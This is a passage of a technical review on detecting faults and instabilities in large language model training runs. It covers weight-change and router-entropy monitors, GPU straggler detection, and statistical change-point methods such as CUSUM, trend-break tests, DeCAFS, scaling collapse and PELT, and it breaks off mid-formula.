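Some faults damage the weights long before the loss changes. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for two such faults, designed by working out where each fault would first leave a lasting trace.

One fault is in FlashAttention, the standard fast code for attention. At low precision, the part that computes gradients can make rounding errors that consistently lean the same way. If M is the average error per sample, then after n samples

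accumulated error = nM + noise of order √n

The consistent part eventually dominates, for the same reason that a CUSUM detects a small shift. The theory also predicts that M lies along only a few directions, so the monitor measures how concentrated recent weight changes are. It subtracts the attention weights of 500 steps ago from the current ones and calculates the stable rank of the difference:

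stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. Each gives the size of the change along one independent direction. The stable rank is one if the whole change lies along a single direction.

One test used a model with 8 billion parameters and injected faults by cutting digits from the numbers that the gradient code uses. Under the most severe fault, the stable rank of recent changes to the weights had fallen to 51% of its value in a healthy run by step 15,000. The stable rank of the weights was still at 96%, because most of their content dated from before the fault had built up. At that point the loss was still falling and benchmark accuracy was still improving. The loss began to rise near step 19,000.

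Under a milder fault, the loss began to rise at step 36,000. The fault showed more clearly in changes to the product of the query and key weights, which attention depends on, than in changes to the separate weights. At step 35,000, a measure of how many directions the change covered was 26% below the healthy run for the product and 17% below for the separate weights.

The other monitor is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. It tracks the entropy of the router's probabilities, which approaches zero when nearly all the probability goes to one expert. High learning rates made the entropy fall, but in several runs it later recovered. Across released models, average entropy ranged from 49% to 94% of its maximum, so no single threshold would suit them all.

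The two monitors responded to different faults. For example, at step 15,000 of the severe attention fault, router entropy differed from the healthy run by less than 0.6%. The monitors could therefore help engineers find the cause of a fault, which a loss alarm cannot do.

Huang and colleagues compared each faulty run with a healthy run of the same model. They set no alarm threshold, so they have no false-alarm rate, and the 4,000 steps are not a detection delay in the control-chart sense. Teams training their largest model have no healthy run to compare it with. A fixed threshold would be hard to set because healthy weight changes can also be concentrated and their stable rank drifts during training. The monitor is most promising where a smaller run of the same design can supply the expected curve.

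### Slow machines

Hardware can also fail by slowing down. A large run splits each step across many GPUs, and the step ends only when the slowest GPU finishes, so one overheated chip or congested network link delays the whole run. Engineers call the slow component a straggler.

Step time is easier to monitor than the loss. Each step normally processes the same number of tokens through the same network, so its expected duration stays constant until the operators change the setup. Step time is therefore close to the stationary process that control charts are designed for. *Flare* (2025) detects slowdowns from hardware changes, such as GPUs running at a lower clock speed, by comparing throughput across steps.

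Step times are still noisy, partly because communication delays vary. *Falcon* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a shared cluster, the standard deviation of these delays divided by their mean was 0.02 over the fast links between GPUs in one server and 0.29 between servers. In mixture-of-experts models, the amount of work also varies with how the router distributes tokens.

*Falcon* applied Bayesian online change-point detection, which updates the probability of a recent change with each observation, to each worker's iteration times. Its successor, which Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *GREYHOUND*, published in 2025, works in three stages:

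1. The change-point algorithm detects that iterations have become longer.
2. The system profiles each group of GPUs, without stopping the job, to find suspicious groups.
3. It pauses training briefly and tests the GPUs and links in those groups.

The system correctly diagnosed 498 of 499 test jobs, according to human inspection. Only 49 had a slowdown, so always answering "no fault" would have been right 90% of the time, but one error in 499 is still a strong result. The test jobs were small and identical, and each repeated the same work for 10,000 iterations, which is nearly ideal for a change-point method. Wu and colleagues examined 27 larger jobs by hand rather than with the system. Sixteen had slowdowns, and the average delay in finishing was 35%.

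In one test job, throughput fell from 0.57 to 0.41 iterations per second, making each iteration 39% longer. If step time normally had a standard deviation of 5%, this would be a shift of almost eight standard deviations, and even a Shewhart chart would detect it at once. Slow communication lasted 24 minutes on average, or about 800 iterations, so detecting it a few dozen steps late would make little difference. For slowdowns like these, finding the responsible component matters more than the choice of detector.

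A slowdown's length is unknown in advance, and restarting the job may lose more time than waiting. The system therefore waits at first. If the slowdown continues, it moves work away from slow GPUs, then rearranges which machines communicate, and restarts from a checkpoint only as a last resort.

### When there is no change to find

A GPU that is slow from the first step produces no change point. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) criticises *Falcon* for overlooking stragglers that affect most steps. That study covered 3,079 job traces, 562 of them from jobs with at least 512 GPUs. It found no stragglers caused by competition for resources in its cluster, which was dedicated to training. The causes that *Falcon* found in a shared cluster therefore do not apply to every cluster.

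Comparing machines with one another solves this problem, because a slow machine stands out from the others even if it has always been slow. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Amazon. The system flags a server when several measurements, such as clock speed and power draw, differ from those of other servers in the same job over consecutive time windows. If the server has a sustained slowdown of about 10%, the system waits until the next checkpoint to respond. At 20% or more, it replaces the server and restarts the job immediately.

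In tests on 1,000 healthy and 1,000 degraded samples, the online monitor wrongly flagged 12.4% of the healthy ones and missed 7.8% of the degraded ones. If 1% of servers were degraded, checking 1,000 servers would catch about nine of the ten degraded ones but also flag about 123 healthy ones. Liu and colleagues therefore run a separate offline test of one to two hours on flagged servers before deciding what to repair. Improving this offline test produced most of the gain in reliability. Adding online monitoring raised the average time between failures from 8.1 to 9.2 hours, and improving the offline test raised it to 16.7 hours.

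Comparing machines requires timings from each one. *SCOUT* (2026) explains that total step time reveals lost throughput but cannot distinguish a slow machine from the machines waiting for it. The operators in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), who trained on 504 GPUs, had no per-step timings, so they noticed slow machines only when speeds differed between sessions.

Collecting detailed records continuously used to add too much overhead. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) kept the overhead under 2% by collecting three lightweight kinds of record instead of running one comprehensive profiler. It compressed each GPU's record of a step's computations from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes, which made it practical to compare thousands of GPUs during training. One of the paper's 4,096-GPU jobs had lost about 7% of its computing time to slow steps. *Mycroft* (2025), which ByteDance uses to trace communication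 between GPUs, detects anomalies within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identifies the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60%.

Predicting a hardware failure is harder than detecting one. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each type of GPU fault. Their system is also called Falcon but is unrelated to the earlier one. It raises an alarm only if the predicted risk stays high, then waits before it can raise another. On the fault type it handled best, it reached an F1 score of 70.6%, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures found. Temperature, power and similar readings also change with the workload, so a new job can look like a failing chip.

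Silent data corruption is even harder to catch, because the faulty chip may run at full speed. *SCOUT* notes that the corruption hides which machine is responsible and which checkpoint is the last safe one. After engineers find the chip, they still have to estimate when it began to fail. If their estimate were too late, they would restart training from already corrupted weights.

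## What happens when the signal drifts within a regime?

A healthy training loss keeps falling, so a test that assumes a constant mean between changes will eventually report the fall as a change.

### How a steady decline triggers an alarm

Suppose a loss falls by 0.01 standard deviations per step and nothing else happens. An engineer monitors it with a two-sided CUSUM, which adds up deviations from a fixed baseline, using a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. Leaving noise aside, the lower sum stays at zero for the first 50 steps, because the loss is still within half a standard deviation of the baseline. It then gains 0.01 at step 51, 0.02 at step 52 and so on, and passes 5 at step 82. For a decline of d standard deviations per step, a slack of k and a threshold of h, the alarm comes after about

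k/d + √(2h/d) steps

In large runs, the loss falls much more slowly relative to its noise. In the second phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the average loss fell from 1.01 at step 50,000 to 0.98 at step 240,000. If the step-to-step noise was still about 0.012, the loss fell by 0.000013 standard deviations per step. *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio for an image generator with 250 million parameters, where the noise was four to seven times the improvement over 10,000 steps.

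Even this decline is too fast for a fixed baseline. Siegmund's approximation gives a typical wait for a false alarm of 1.1 million steps for a CUSUM with a threshold of 12.75 when the loss is flat, but only about 20,000 when it declines at the *K2-Horizon* rate. Averaging the loss over blocks of 100 steps makes the problem worse. It cuts the noise tenfold, but the loss falls a hundred times as far from one block to the next as from one step to the next. The decline is then 0.013 standard deviations per block, close to the rate in the opening example.

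The baseline would go out of date even if a team worried only about a rising loss and ignored the lower sum. By the end of that *K2-Horizon* phase, the loss was 2.5 standard deviations below its level at step 50,000, so a lasting rise from there would have to exceed three standard deviations before the upper sum started to build.

Offline methods have the same weakness. A least-squares search for shifts in the mean approximates a slope with a series of flat segments. For a straight decline at the *K2-Horizon* rate over those 190,000 steps, with the common penalty of 2 log n per break, the best fit has about 20 segments, so the search would report about 20 regimes instead of one.

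### Noise that changes or persists

The spread of the noise can also drift. Halving the batch size would raise the noise in the loss by up to 41%. By Siegmund's approximation, a 41% increase would shorten the in-control run length of the textbook CUSUM from 465 observations to about 47, even if the mean did not move.

Autocorrelation does similar damage without any visible change in the spread. The simplest model is

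ε(t) = φ ε(t−1) + ν(t)

where ν(t) is fresh independent noise and φ is the correlation between neighbouring values. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). When φ is positive, a high value tends to follow another high value, so errors take longer to cancel. The sum of n values has a variance of about

n σ² (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

instead of nσ². A CUSUM is a sum, so this factor has a large effect on its false alarms. With a slack of 0.5 and a variance factor of V, the run length grows roughly as e^(h/V) instead of e^h.

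At φ = 0.1 the factor is only 1.22, yet the chart's run length at a threshold of 12.75 falls from 1.1 million steps to roughly 120,000. At φ = 0.5 it falls to several hundred steps. Restoring the original run length would then take a threshold nearly three times as high, which would make detection nearly three times as slow.

A Shewhart chart doesn't accumulate observations, so it is less affected, provided that its σ comes from the overall spread of the data. The small-batch method of estimating σ from successive differences gives too low a value here, because neighbouring values are too alike. At φ = 0.5 the estimate is 71% of the true σ. The nominal 3σ limits are then at 2.1σ, and about one healthy observation in 29 falls outside them instead of one in 370.

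Training streams need different treatment because they differ in how correlated their values are from step to step. Each step uses a new batch, so much of the noise in the raw loss is close to independent. Weight norms are highly correlated because each update changes the weights only slightly. Smoothing also creates correlation, since neighbouring values in a 100-step moving average share 99 of their 100 terms. A detector should therefore work on the raw loss, even if engineers prefer to view the smoothed curve.

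### When slow wandering looks like regimes

In a long-memory process, correlations fade so slowly that even distant observations remain correlated. The series can spend long stretches above or below its mean without any change in the process. Francis Diebold and Atsushi Inoue showed in 2001 that regime switching can produce the same statistical signature if the switches are rare relative to the length of the record.

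For example, if a two-state process switches with a probability of 1 in 5,000 at each step, its states 1,000 steps apart have a correlation of 0.67, because it usually stays in the same regime over that interval. A record of 20,000 steps contains about four switches, too few to show whether the correlation eventually decays quickly, as it would with regime switching, or slowly, as it would with long memory.

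Slowly decaying correlation can also make a signal appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose the correlation between observations k steps apart falls in proportion to k^(−0.4). The standard error of an average of n observations then shrinks roughly as n^(−0.2), instead of the n^(−0.5) for independent observations. For 10,000 observations, this is 0.16 standard deviations instead of 0.01, so a test that assumes independence would treat ordinary fluctuations in the average as a shift of many standard errors.

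An engineer who believes the loss switched regimes will look for an event at the estimated time of the switch, but under long memory there may be no event to find. A single loss curve is seldom enough to tell the two explanations apart, but a second run can help. In *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models were trained on the same batches at every step, and so were the 7-billion and 32-billion models. If the losses of both models in a pair drift together, the data are the likely cause. Subtracting one loss from the other should also remove much of the batch noise, although the team does not report trying this.

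### Differencing and residual charts

Differencing replaces each observation with its change from the one before. This turns a steady decline into a small constant, and it is the right treatment for a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. With independent noise, however, differencing makes a lasting shift harder to detect. A shift of one standard deviation appears in only one difference, and the noise in the differenced series has a 41% larger standard deviation. Kejriwal and Perron, in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* (2010), warn that break tests on differenced data have very poor properties when the noise is stationary.

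In 1988 Layth Alwan and Harry Roberts proposed a gentler correction. The analyst fits a time-series model, predicts each observation from earlier ones, and charts the prediction errors, or residuals. For AR(1) noise around a known mean, the residual is

e(t) = z(t) − φ z(t−1)

If the model is correct, the residuals are independent, so the ordinary tables of run lengths apply again.

On this chart, the first residual after a shift contains the whole shift. Later predictions partly account for the higher level, so later residuals contain only a fraction 1 − φ of the shift. The table gives the effect of a one-sigma shift, measured in standard deviations of the residuals.

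| φ | Variance factor | First residual | Later residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.29 | 0.23 |

At φ = 0.9, a large sudden shift is easier to detect than in independent noise, but only for one observation. If a Shewhart chart misses it, a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 cannot detect it later, because the later residuals average less than the slack. A CUSUM with a smaller slack can, but its delay grows in proportion to the variance factor. Residual charts therefore correct the false-alarm rate, but they cannot restore information lost to correlation.

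Residual charts also need an accurate model. If the true φ is 0.5 and the analyst uses 0.4, the residuals still have a variance factor of 1.42, which multiplies false alarms by roughly 30 at a threshold of 12.75. A model estimated from a few hundred steps is therefore not accurate enough for a chart that must run for a million steps.

### Testing for a change in slope

If the loss is expected to fall, it makes sense to ask whether the rate of decline changed. A trend-break test fits a line whose slope may change at an unknown date. The difficulty is the noise around the line, which the test describes as

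u(t) = α u(t−1) + e(t)

When α is below one, shocks fade and the noise is stationary. When α equals one, shocks never fade, a condition called a unit root. The two cases usually need different critical values. An analyst could test for a unit root first, but a break in the trend distorts that test, so testing for either one seems to require knowing whether the other is present.

Perron and Yabu (2007), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, found a way around this. The analyst fits the trend, estimates α from what is left over, and sets it to exactly one if the estimate is close enough. Next, the analyst subtracts α times the previous value from every observation and predictor, which leaves nearly independent errors. A regression on the transformed data gives a test statistic W for each possible break date, and the test combines them:

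log [ average over dates of exp(W/2) ]

The critical values for this statistic are almost the same for both kinds of noise. When testing one slope break against two, at the 5% level with 15% trimming, Kejriwal and Perron give 2.19 for stationary noise and 2.22 for a unit root, so the analyst can use the larger value. In many cases the test detects breaks almost as often as it would if α were known.

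The test is valid under both stationary and unit-root noise, but it is more powerful under stationary noise. When there is a further break, Kejriwal and Perron's statistic grows with the cube of the record length under stationary noise, but only in proportion to the length under a unit root. They note that with a unit root, an analyst cannot reliably count pure level shifts of a fixed size, even in a very long record. This makes sense because every shock in such a series is itself a permanent shift in level.

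A straight trend also describes a loss curve poorly. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a power law to their held-out loss, and a straight line from 200 to 400 billion tokens differs from that curve by only 0.008 at the midpoint. But over 40,000 steps with noise of 0.03, that slight bend would push the statistic for a break above 200, while the critical values are in the teens. A piecewise-linear fit would split the smooth curve into segments and report the joins as changes.

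*Testing for Flexible Nonlinear Trends with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component* (Perron, Shintani and Yabu, 2015) extended the approach to smooth curves built from sine and cosine waves. For a training loss, a simpler remedy is to make both axes logarithmic. A power law then becomes a straight line, so a bend is a change in the power law itself.

### Loss deceleration

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found such a bend early in the training of language models and named it loss deceleration. They fitted a curve with two nearly straight segments in log–log coordinates:

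L(t) − a = b t^(−c₀) × (1 + (t/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here a is the loss that no amount of training would remove, d₁ is the step at the bend, and f₁ sets how gradual the bend is. The slope is −c₀ before the bend and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. The table gives some of the estimates, including those for two public models called OLMo.

| Model size | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Rate of decline afterwards |
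|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 |

At a rate of 0.053, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 3.6%. The loss curves of larger models bend at a lower loss and then fall faster.

The bend coincides with a change in how individual tokens contribute to the loss. The overall improvement is M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the change in loss per token and D is the share of those changes that cancels because some tokens improve while others get worse. During deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slowed improvement by a factor of 1.5, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slowed it by a factor of ten. This token-level measurement makes the deceleration more convincing than the bend in a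 fitted curve alone.

The date of the bend is less certain. Mircea and colleagues attribute the late bend in the 7-billion-parameter model to its warmup, which lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, so the operators' schedule probably influences the timing. The formula also contains exactly one bend, so fitting it cannot show how many there are. An analyst could easily miss the bend, because a chart of the mean would show no jump and, in a long run, the usual 15% trim would exclude it.

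### Allowing the level to wander

Sometimes a stream moves about between changes without following any curve that an analyst could write down in advance. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, built a method called DeCAFS for this case. It models the data as

y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)
μ(t) = μ(t−1) + w(t) + δ(t)

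The noise ε(t) is AR(1). The level μ(t) takes a small random step w(t) each time, with standard deviation σ_w, and δ(t) is zero except at a change point. The program finds the levels and change points that minimize a total penalty for steps, noise and change points. Each step adds its square divided by σ_w², and each change point adds a fixed β. A step therefore counts as a change point when it is larger than σ_w √β. With β = 2 log n and 450,000 observations, that threshold is about 5σ_w.

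The DeCAFS paper illustrates the problem with about 4,000 measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole, where abrupt changes mark new layers of rock. A standard method found far too many changes. Raising the penalty to allow for autocorrelation helped, but the method still found too many. DeCAFS gave a much more plausible set in a fraction of a second.

In simulations that contained change points, DeCAFS was the most accurate method when the autocorrelation was high or the level drifted. Raising the penalty of an ordinary method worked surprisingly well up to an autocorrelation of about 0.5, so it is a reasonable first remedy for a mildly correlated stream.

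Allowing the level to wander between changes limits how small a shift can be detected, even with unlimited data. If the level were fixed between changes, enough data on each side would make any shift detectable, but old observations give little information about where a wandering level was just before a change. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of one and the level wanders by 0.1 per step, the standard error of an estimated shift can never fall below about 0.45. With the penalty for 450,000 observations, DeCAFS would then usually miss shifts smaller than about 2.3 standard deviations, however long they lasted.

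Training losses also drift too slowly for the usual settings. DeCAFS estimates σ_w from how the spread of y(t + k) − y(t) grows with the gap k, and Romano and colleagues used gaps of up to 15 observations. At the *K2-Horizon* rate, the loss falls by only 0.0002 standard deviations over 15 steps, which is too little to distinguish from noise. DeCAFS would probably set σ_w close to zero and then fit the decline with false change points. The same failure occurred in Romano and colleagues' tests when the mean followed a slow wave with no abrupt changes. In about half the simulations, DeCAFS attributed the wave to autocorrelated noise, and false positives increased. An analyst should therefore remove the expected decline first, or estimate σ_w over much longer gaps.

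### Ignoring changes that are too small to matter

With hundreds of thousands of observations, a test can detect differences too small to act on. Dette and Wu (2018), in *Detecting Relevant Changes in the Mean of Non-Stationary Processes*, instead test whether the mean was more than c away from its starting value for more than a fraction Δ of the record. Their test allows the mean to drift smoothly and the spread and correlations of the noise to change over time.

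The method estimates the mean with a smooth curve and measures the share of the record that lies beyond the limit. It then simulates noise that resembles the data to estimate how large that share could be by chance. The analyst can also test for rises or falls alone.

A raw training loss should move away from its starting value, so that value is the wrong baseline for it. A team could instead apply the test to the difference between the loss and its expected curve. For a phase of 240,000 steps, the team might set c to 0.02 and Δ to 5%. The test would then check whether the loss was at least 0.02 above the curve for more than 12,000 steps in total. A 151-step excursion would not count, however high, so this test cannot replace a spike detector. It also needs the complete record, and its theory assumes that the mean moves without jumps. Its main advantage is that the team must state in advance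 how large and how long a change must be to count, which an ordinary significance test does not require.

### Other runs as a baseline

All these remedies estimate the expected curve from the run itself. Smaller runs of the same design offer another source. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that loss curves from models of different sizes can fall onto one curve after a simple rescaling, which they call scaling collapse. If x is the fraction of training completed, the rescaled loss is

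ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

where L₀ is the estimated loss that no model could remove. Every curve ends at one by construction, so only the agreement before the end is informative.

A standard scaling law explains why collapse is possible. Suppose the loss after t tokens for a model with p parameters is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

If each model trains until the token term is r times the parameter term, then

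ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and the model size has cancelled out. Training every model for the length that makes best use of its computing budget keeps r the same.

Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with 10 million to 80 million parameters on images and chess games. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled loss curves of different models matched closely for up to the last half of training. The differences between them were smaller than the variation in a single model's loss between seeds. Dividing each curve by its final loss partly cancels chance variation late in a run, because that variation tends to affect the final loss too. In the chess experiments, the curves no longer matched when training data increased too quickly with model size, although the final losses were only slightly worse.

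Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the shape of the curve depends on three settings:

- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the learning-rate schedule
- the AdamW timescale, τ = B / (ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and D the total number of training tokens.

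The timescale is roughly the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. Curves collapse when all three settings match. The Llama-2 curves do not collapse, because the models differ in tokens per parameter and timescale. Bergsma and colleagues aligned curves best by dividing by the final loss without subtracting L₀, whereas Qiu and colleagues needed to subtract it.

*K2-Horizon* provides a check at a larger scale, with four models of 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The paper divided each model's loss by its median over the final 1% of steps and measured progress from the end of warmup. The four curves followed nearly the same path, even though only the 36-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts.

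This agreement is encouraging but hard to interpret. The models were trained on about 680 to 5,800 tokens per active parameter, so they did not meet the matching condition that Bergsma and colleagues describe. The condition may be less strict than it seems, or the plot may be too coarse to show the mismatch. Dividing by the whole loss also compresses the curves. Under the power law of Donaghy and colleagues, the loss after a tenth of training is only 12% above its final value, so even different runs would look alike from then on. A measured gap between the curves, like the one Qiu and colleagues computed, would be better evidence than a plot.

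### A fault that the raw loss hid

Bergsma and colleagues used collapse to investigate a problem in a 1.8-billion-parameter run. The smoothed training loss rose suddenly, but only after 90% of training. When they compared the run with a 500-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, they found that the two curves had begun to separate at around 60%. The run processed about 126 billion tokens between those points.

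The earlier date changed the diagnosis, because a problem near the end could have come from repeated data, but the separation at 60% coincided with a restart on a different allocation of machines. The researchers reran the model with different batch sizes and compared each result with the reference curve. They traced the fault to a bug in the loss computation that appeared only at certain batch sizes per machine. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the separation, the run followed the reference closely.

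A 500-million-parameter reference takes about 8% as much compute to train as the 1.8-billion model, because it is smaller and needs fewer tokens. That is practical for most teams. This case is strong evidence that a reference curve can show when a slow fault began, but weaker evidence that it can detect one during training, because the researchers set no alarm threshold and measured no false-alarm rate. Some healthy runs also left the reference. In the same series, larger models separated from it late in training because they improved more than expected on the training data, while their held-out loss followed the expected path.

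### Monitoring before the final loss is known

Collapse divides by the final loss, which is unknown during the run. Bergsma and colleagues considered two substitutes, one of which is a power-law forecast of the final loss from smaller models. An error in the forecast moves the whole rescaled curve up or down by the same percentage. For a loss near one with noise of 0.012, a 1% error looks like a lasting shift of 0.8 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 12.75 would raise an alarm in about 40 steps. A forecast within 1% is already good. Even when Mircea and colleagues fitted their two-slope formula to finished runs, it typically came within 1% of the final loss.

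The other substitute, which Bergsma and colleagues used, is the divisor that best aligns the new curve with the smallest model's between 25% and 50% of training. This removes the constant error, but monitoring can begin only halfway through the run. A fault that started at 30% would distort the alignment, which would partly hide the fault. The fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter run began at 60%, late enough to avoid this problem.

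A team could combine a forecast with a moving baseline by charting changes in the gap between the run and the forecast instead of the size of the gap. A constant forecasting error would then have little effect, but a fault that grew slowly enough would go undetected, as with any moving baseline.

The reference must also go through the same planned changes as the run. Bergsma and colleagues caution that new data late in training may alter the pattern. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, which had the most rollbacks per step, was not among the four the team compared. A useful reference for it would have needed the same data change and optimiser restart at the same fraction of training.

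## What happens when the number of regimes is unknown?

When the number of changes is known, an analyst can estimate when they happened by comparing how well different change times fit the data. Comparing fits cannot determine the number of changes, because the largest number allowed would always fit best. The analyst has to decide how much the fit must improve before chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

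### Why the standard test fails

The usual way to compare a simple model with a more complicated one is the likelihood-ratio test. The analyst fits both and computes

LR = 2 (log L₂ − log L₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are the highest likelihoods that the one-regime and two-regime models reach. If the simpler model is true, LR normally follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. A two-state version of Hamilton's regime-switching model has three extra parameters, which are the second state's mean and two transition probabilities.

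When the data contain only one regime, some of the two-state model's parameters have no true values. The model can represent a single regime with two states that have the same mean, which leaves the transition probabilities arbitrary, or with a second state that is never entered, which leaves that state's mean arbitrary. Fitting selects the arbitrary values that best match the noise, so the test statistic no longer follows a chi-squared distribution. R. B. Davies analysed this general problem in 1977 and 1987, and Andrews's critical values for an unknown break date solve one case of it.

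*MSTest* (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2024) lists further difficulties that Hansen identified in 1992. The slope of the likelihood can be zero at the one-regime solution, the transition probabilities can be at their limits of zero or one, and the likelihood can have several peaks, so a program may stop at the wrong peak.

Normal noise makes a second regime harder to detect. If two regimes have slightly different means and the process switches often, the data look like a single normal distribution with a slightly larger variance. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) shows that the smallest detectable difference then shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−1/8) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 256 times as much data instead of four times.

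Researchers solved the testing problem in stages. Hansen found an upper bound for the distribution of LR, which gives a cautious test of one regime against two. In 2007, Jin Seo Cho and Halbert White derived an actual distribution, but they ignored the order of the data and treated the state at each time as an independent draw. Kasahara and Shimotsu accounted for the order and extended the theory to tests of M regimes against M + 1, for any M. They also proved that a parametric bootstrap works. It is like Hansen's simulation for US growth, except that the analyst generates the artificial data from the fitted M-regime model and fits both models to each data set.

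That proof assumes a stationary process in which any state can follow any other, so it does not cover a network that acquires an ability and never loses it. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour offer a simulation test that does not require stationarity and can compare M regimes with M + 2 or more, but it takes a lot of computation. Even 99 simulated data sets would need about 200 model fits.

### Testing for one more break

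The sequential approach to structural breaks can also choose the number of breaks, by adding them until no segment shows another significant break. In Bai and Perron's version, the threshold for significance must rise with the number of segments. Nine breaks make ten segments, so testing for a tenth break at an overall 5% level requires testing each segment at about the 0.5% level.

The procedure can stop too early when two changes cancel. Suppose the loss rises by one standard deviation for 100 steps in the middle of a 10,000-step record and then returns. In units of the noise variance, fitting both breaks reduces the total squared error by 99, but the best single break near the rise reduces it by only about 1. A test for a first break would miss the change, and the procedure would stop. Bai and Perron therefore also proposed testing no breaks against any number up to a chosen maximum, which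 is a better starting point for data with loss spikes.

### How a penalty sets the count

Another approach is to charge a fixed price β for each break and minimise

total squared error / σ² + β × (number of breaks)

Take twelve observations with a noise variance of one:

0, 1, −1, 0, 3, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, 5

They look like three levels, around 0, 3 and 5. For each number of breaks, the table shows the lowest possible squared error and the total after adding each penalty. The lowest total for each penalty is in bold.

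| Breaks | Squared error | β = 0.8 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 19.0 | **24.0** |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.6 | **16.0** | 26.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 24.0 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | **7.0** | 28.0 | 53.0 |

The same data have one, two or five breaks, depending on β. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a standard way to choose β. It adds log n for every parameter, and each break adds two parameters, a new level and a date. The penalty per break is therefore 2 log n, which is 5.0 for twelve observations and 26 for a loss logged at 450,000 steps. With a penalty of 26, a one-sigma rise that later reverses must last about 52 steps before BIC favors including its two breaks.

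BIC assumes that the model within each segment is right. If the true curve is a smooth decline, BIC selects more breaks as the sampling rate rises, so the number of segments is not a count of regimes. In the previous section, the best fit to a straight decline over 190,000 steps at the *K2-Horizon* rate had about 20 segments. With eight times as many independent observations over the same total decline, it would have about 38.

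Another check is to vary the penalty β. In the twelve-number example, two breaks remain the best answer for any β between 1 and 8. For the straight decline, changing β by about 16% is enough to change the best answer from 20 segments to another number. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an algorithm that solves the problem for a whole range of penalties, so an analyst can report the range of β over which each number of segments is best.

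### PELT

Rebecca Killick, Paul Fearnhead and Idris Eckley made the penalised search fast enough for long records in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). Their algorithm is PELT, for pruned exact linear time. Let F(t) be the lowest penalised cost for the first t observations, and C(s+1, t) the cost of one segment from s + 1 to t. Then

F(t) = min over s < t of [ F(s) + C(s+1, t) + β ], with F(0) = −β

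Here s is the position of the last break. As in Bai and Perron's dynamic programming, checking every earlier s makes the work grow with the square of the record length. PELT permanently discards any s for which

F(s) + C(s+1, t) ≥ F(t)

Suppose a later segmentation has its last break at such an s. Adding a break at t cannot raise the total cost of the segments, and the best segmentation up to t is at least as good as the one that breaks at s. From then on, a last break at t is therefore at least as good as one at s. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) states the assumption behind this step, that splitting a segment reduces its cost before the penalty by at least a known constant. For squared error, that constant is zero.

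After six observations in the twelve-number example with β = 5, PELT has discarded every candidate for the last break except those after the fourth, fifth and sixth observations.

PELT's running time is proportional to the record length only if the number of changes grows in proportion to that length. In a stable run with few changes, PELT can discard few candidate change points, so averaging the loss over blocks may still be necessary. PELT finds the exact optimum for whatever penalty and segment model the analyst supplies, so its speed does not make the estimated number of changes more accurate.

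### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length r(t), the number of observations since the last change, so they don't need to choose the number of changes. The run length grows by one at each step or drops to zero. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, so it doesn't need to select a single set of breaks. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu with independently deriving the same kind of calculation in 2007.

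The analyst supplies two things. The first is the hazard H, the probability that a run ends at a given length:

H(g) = P(gap = g) / P(gap ≥ g)

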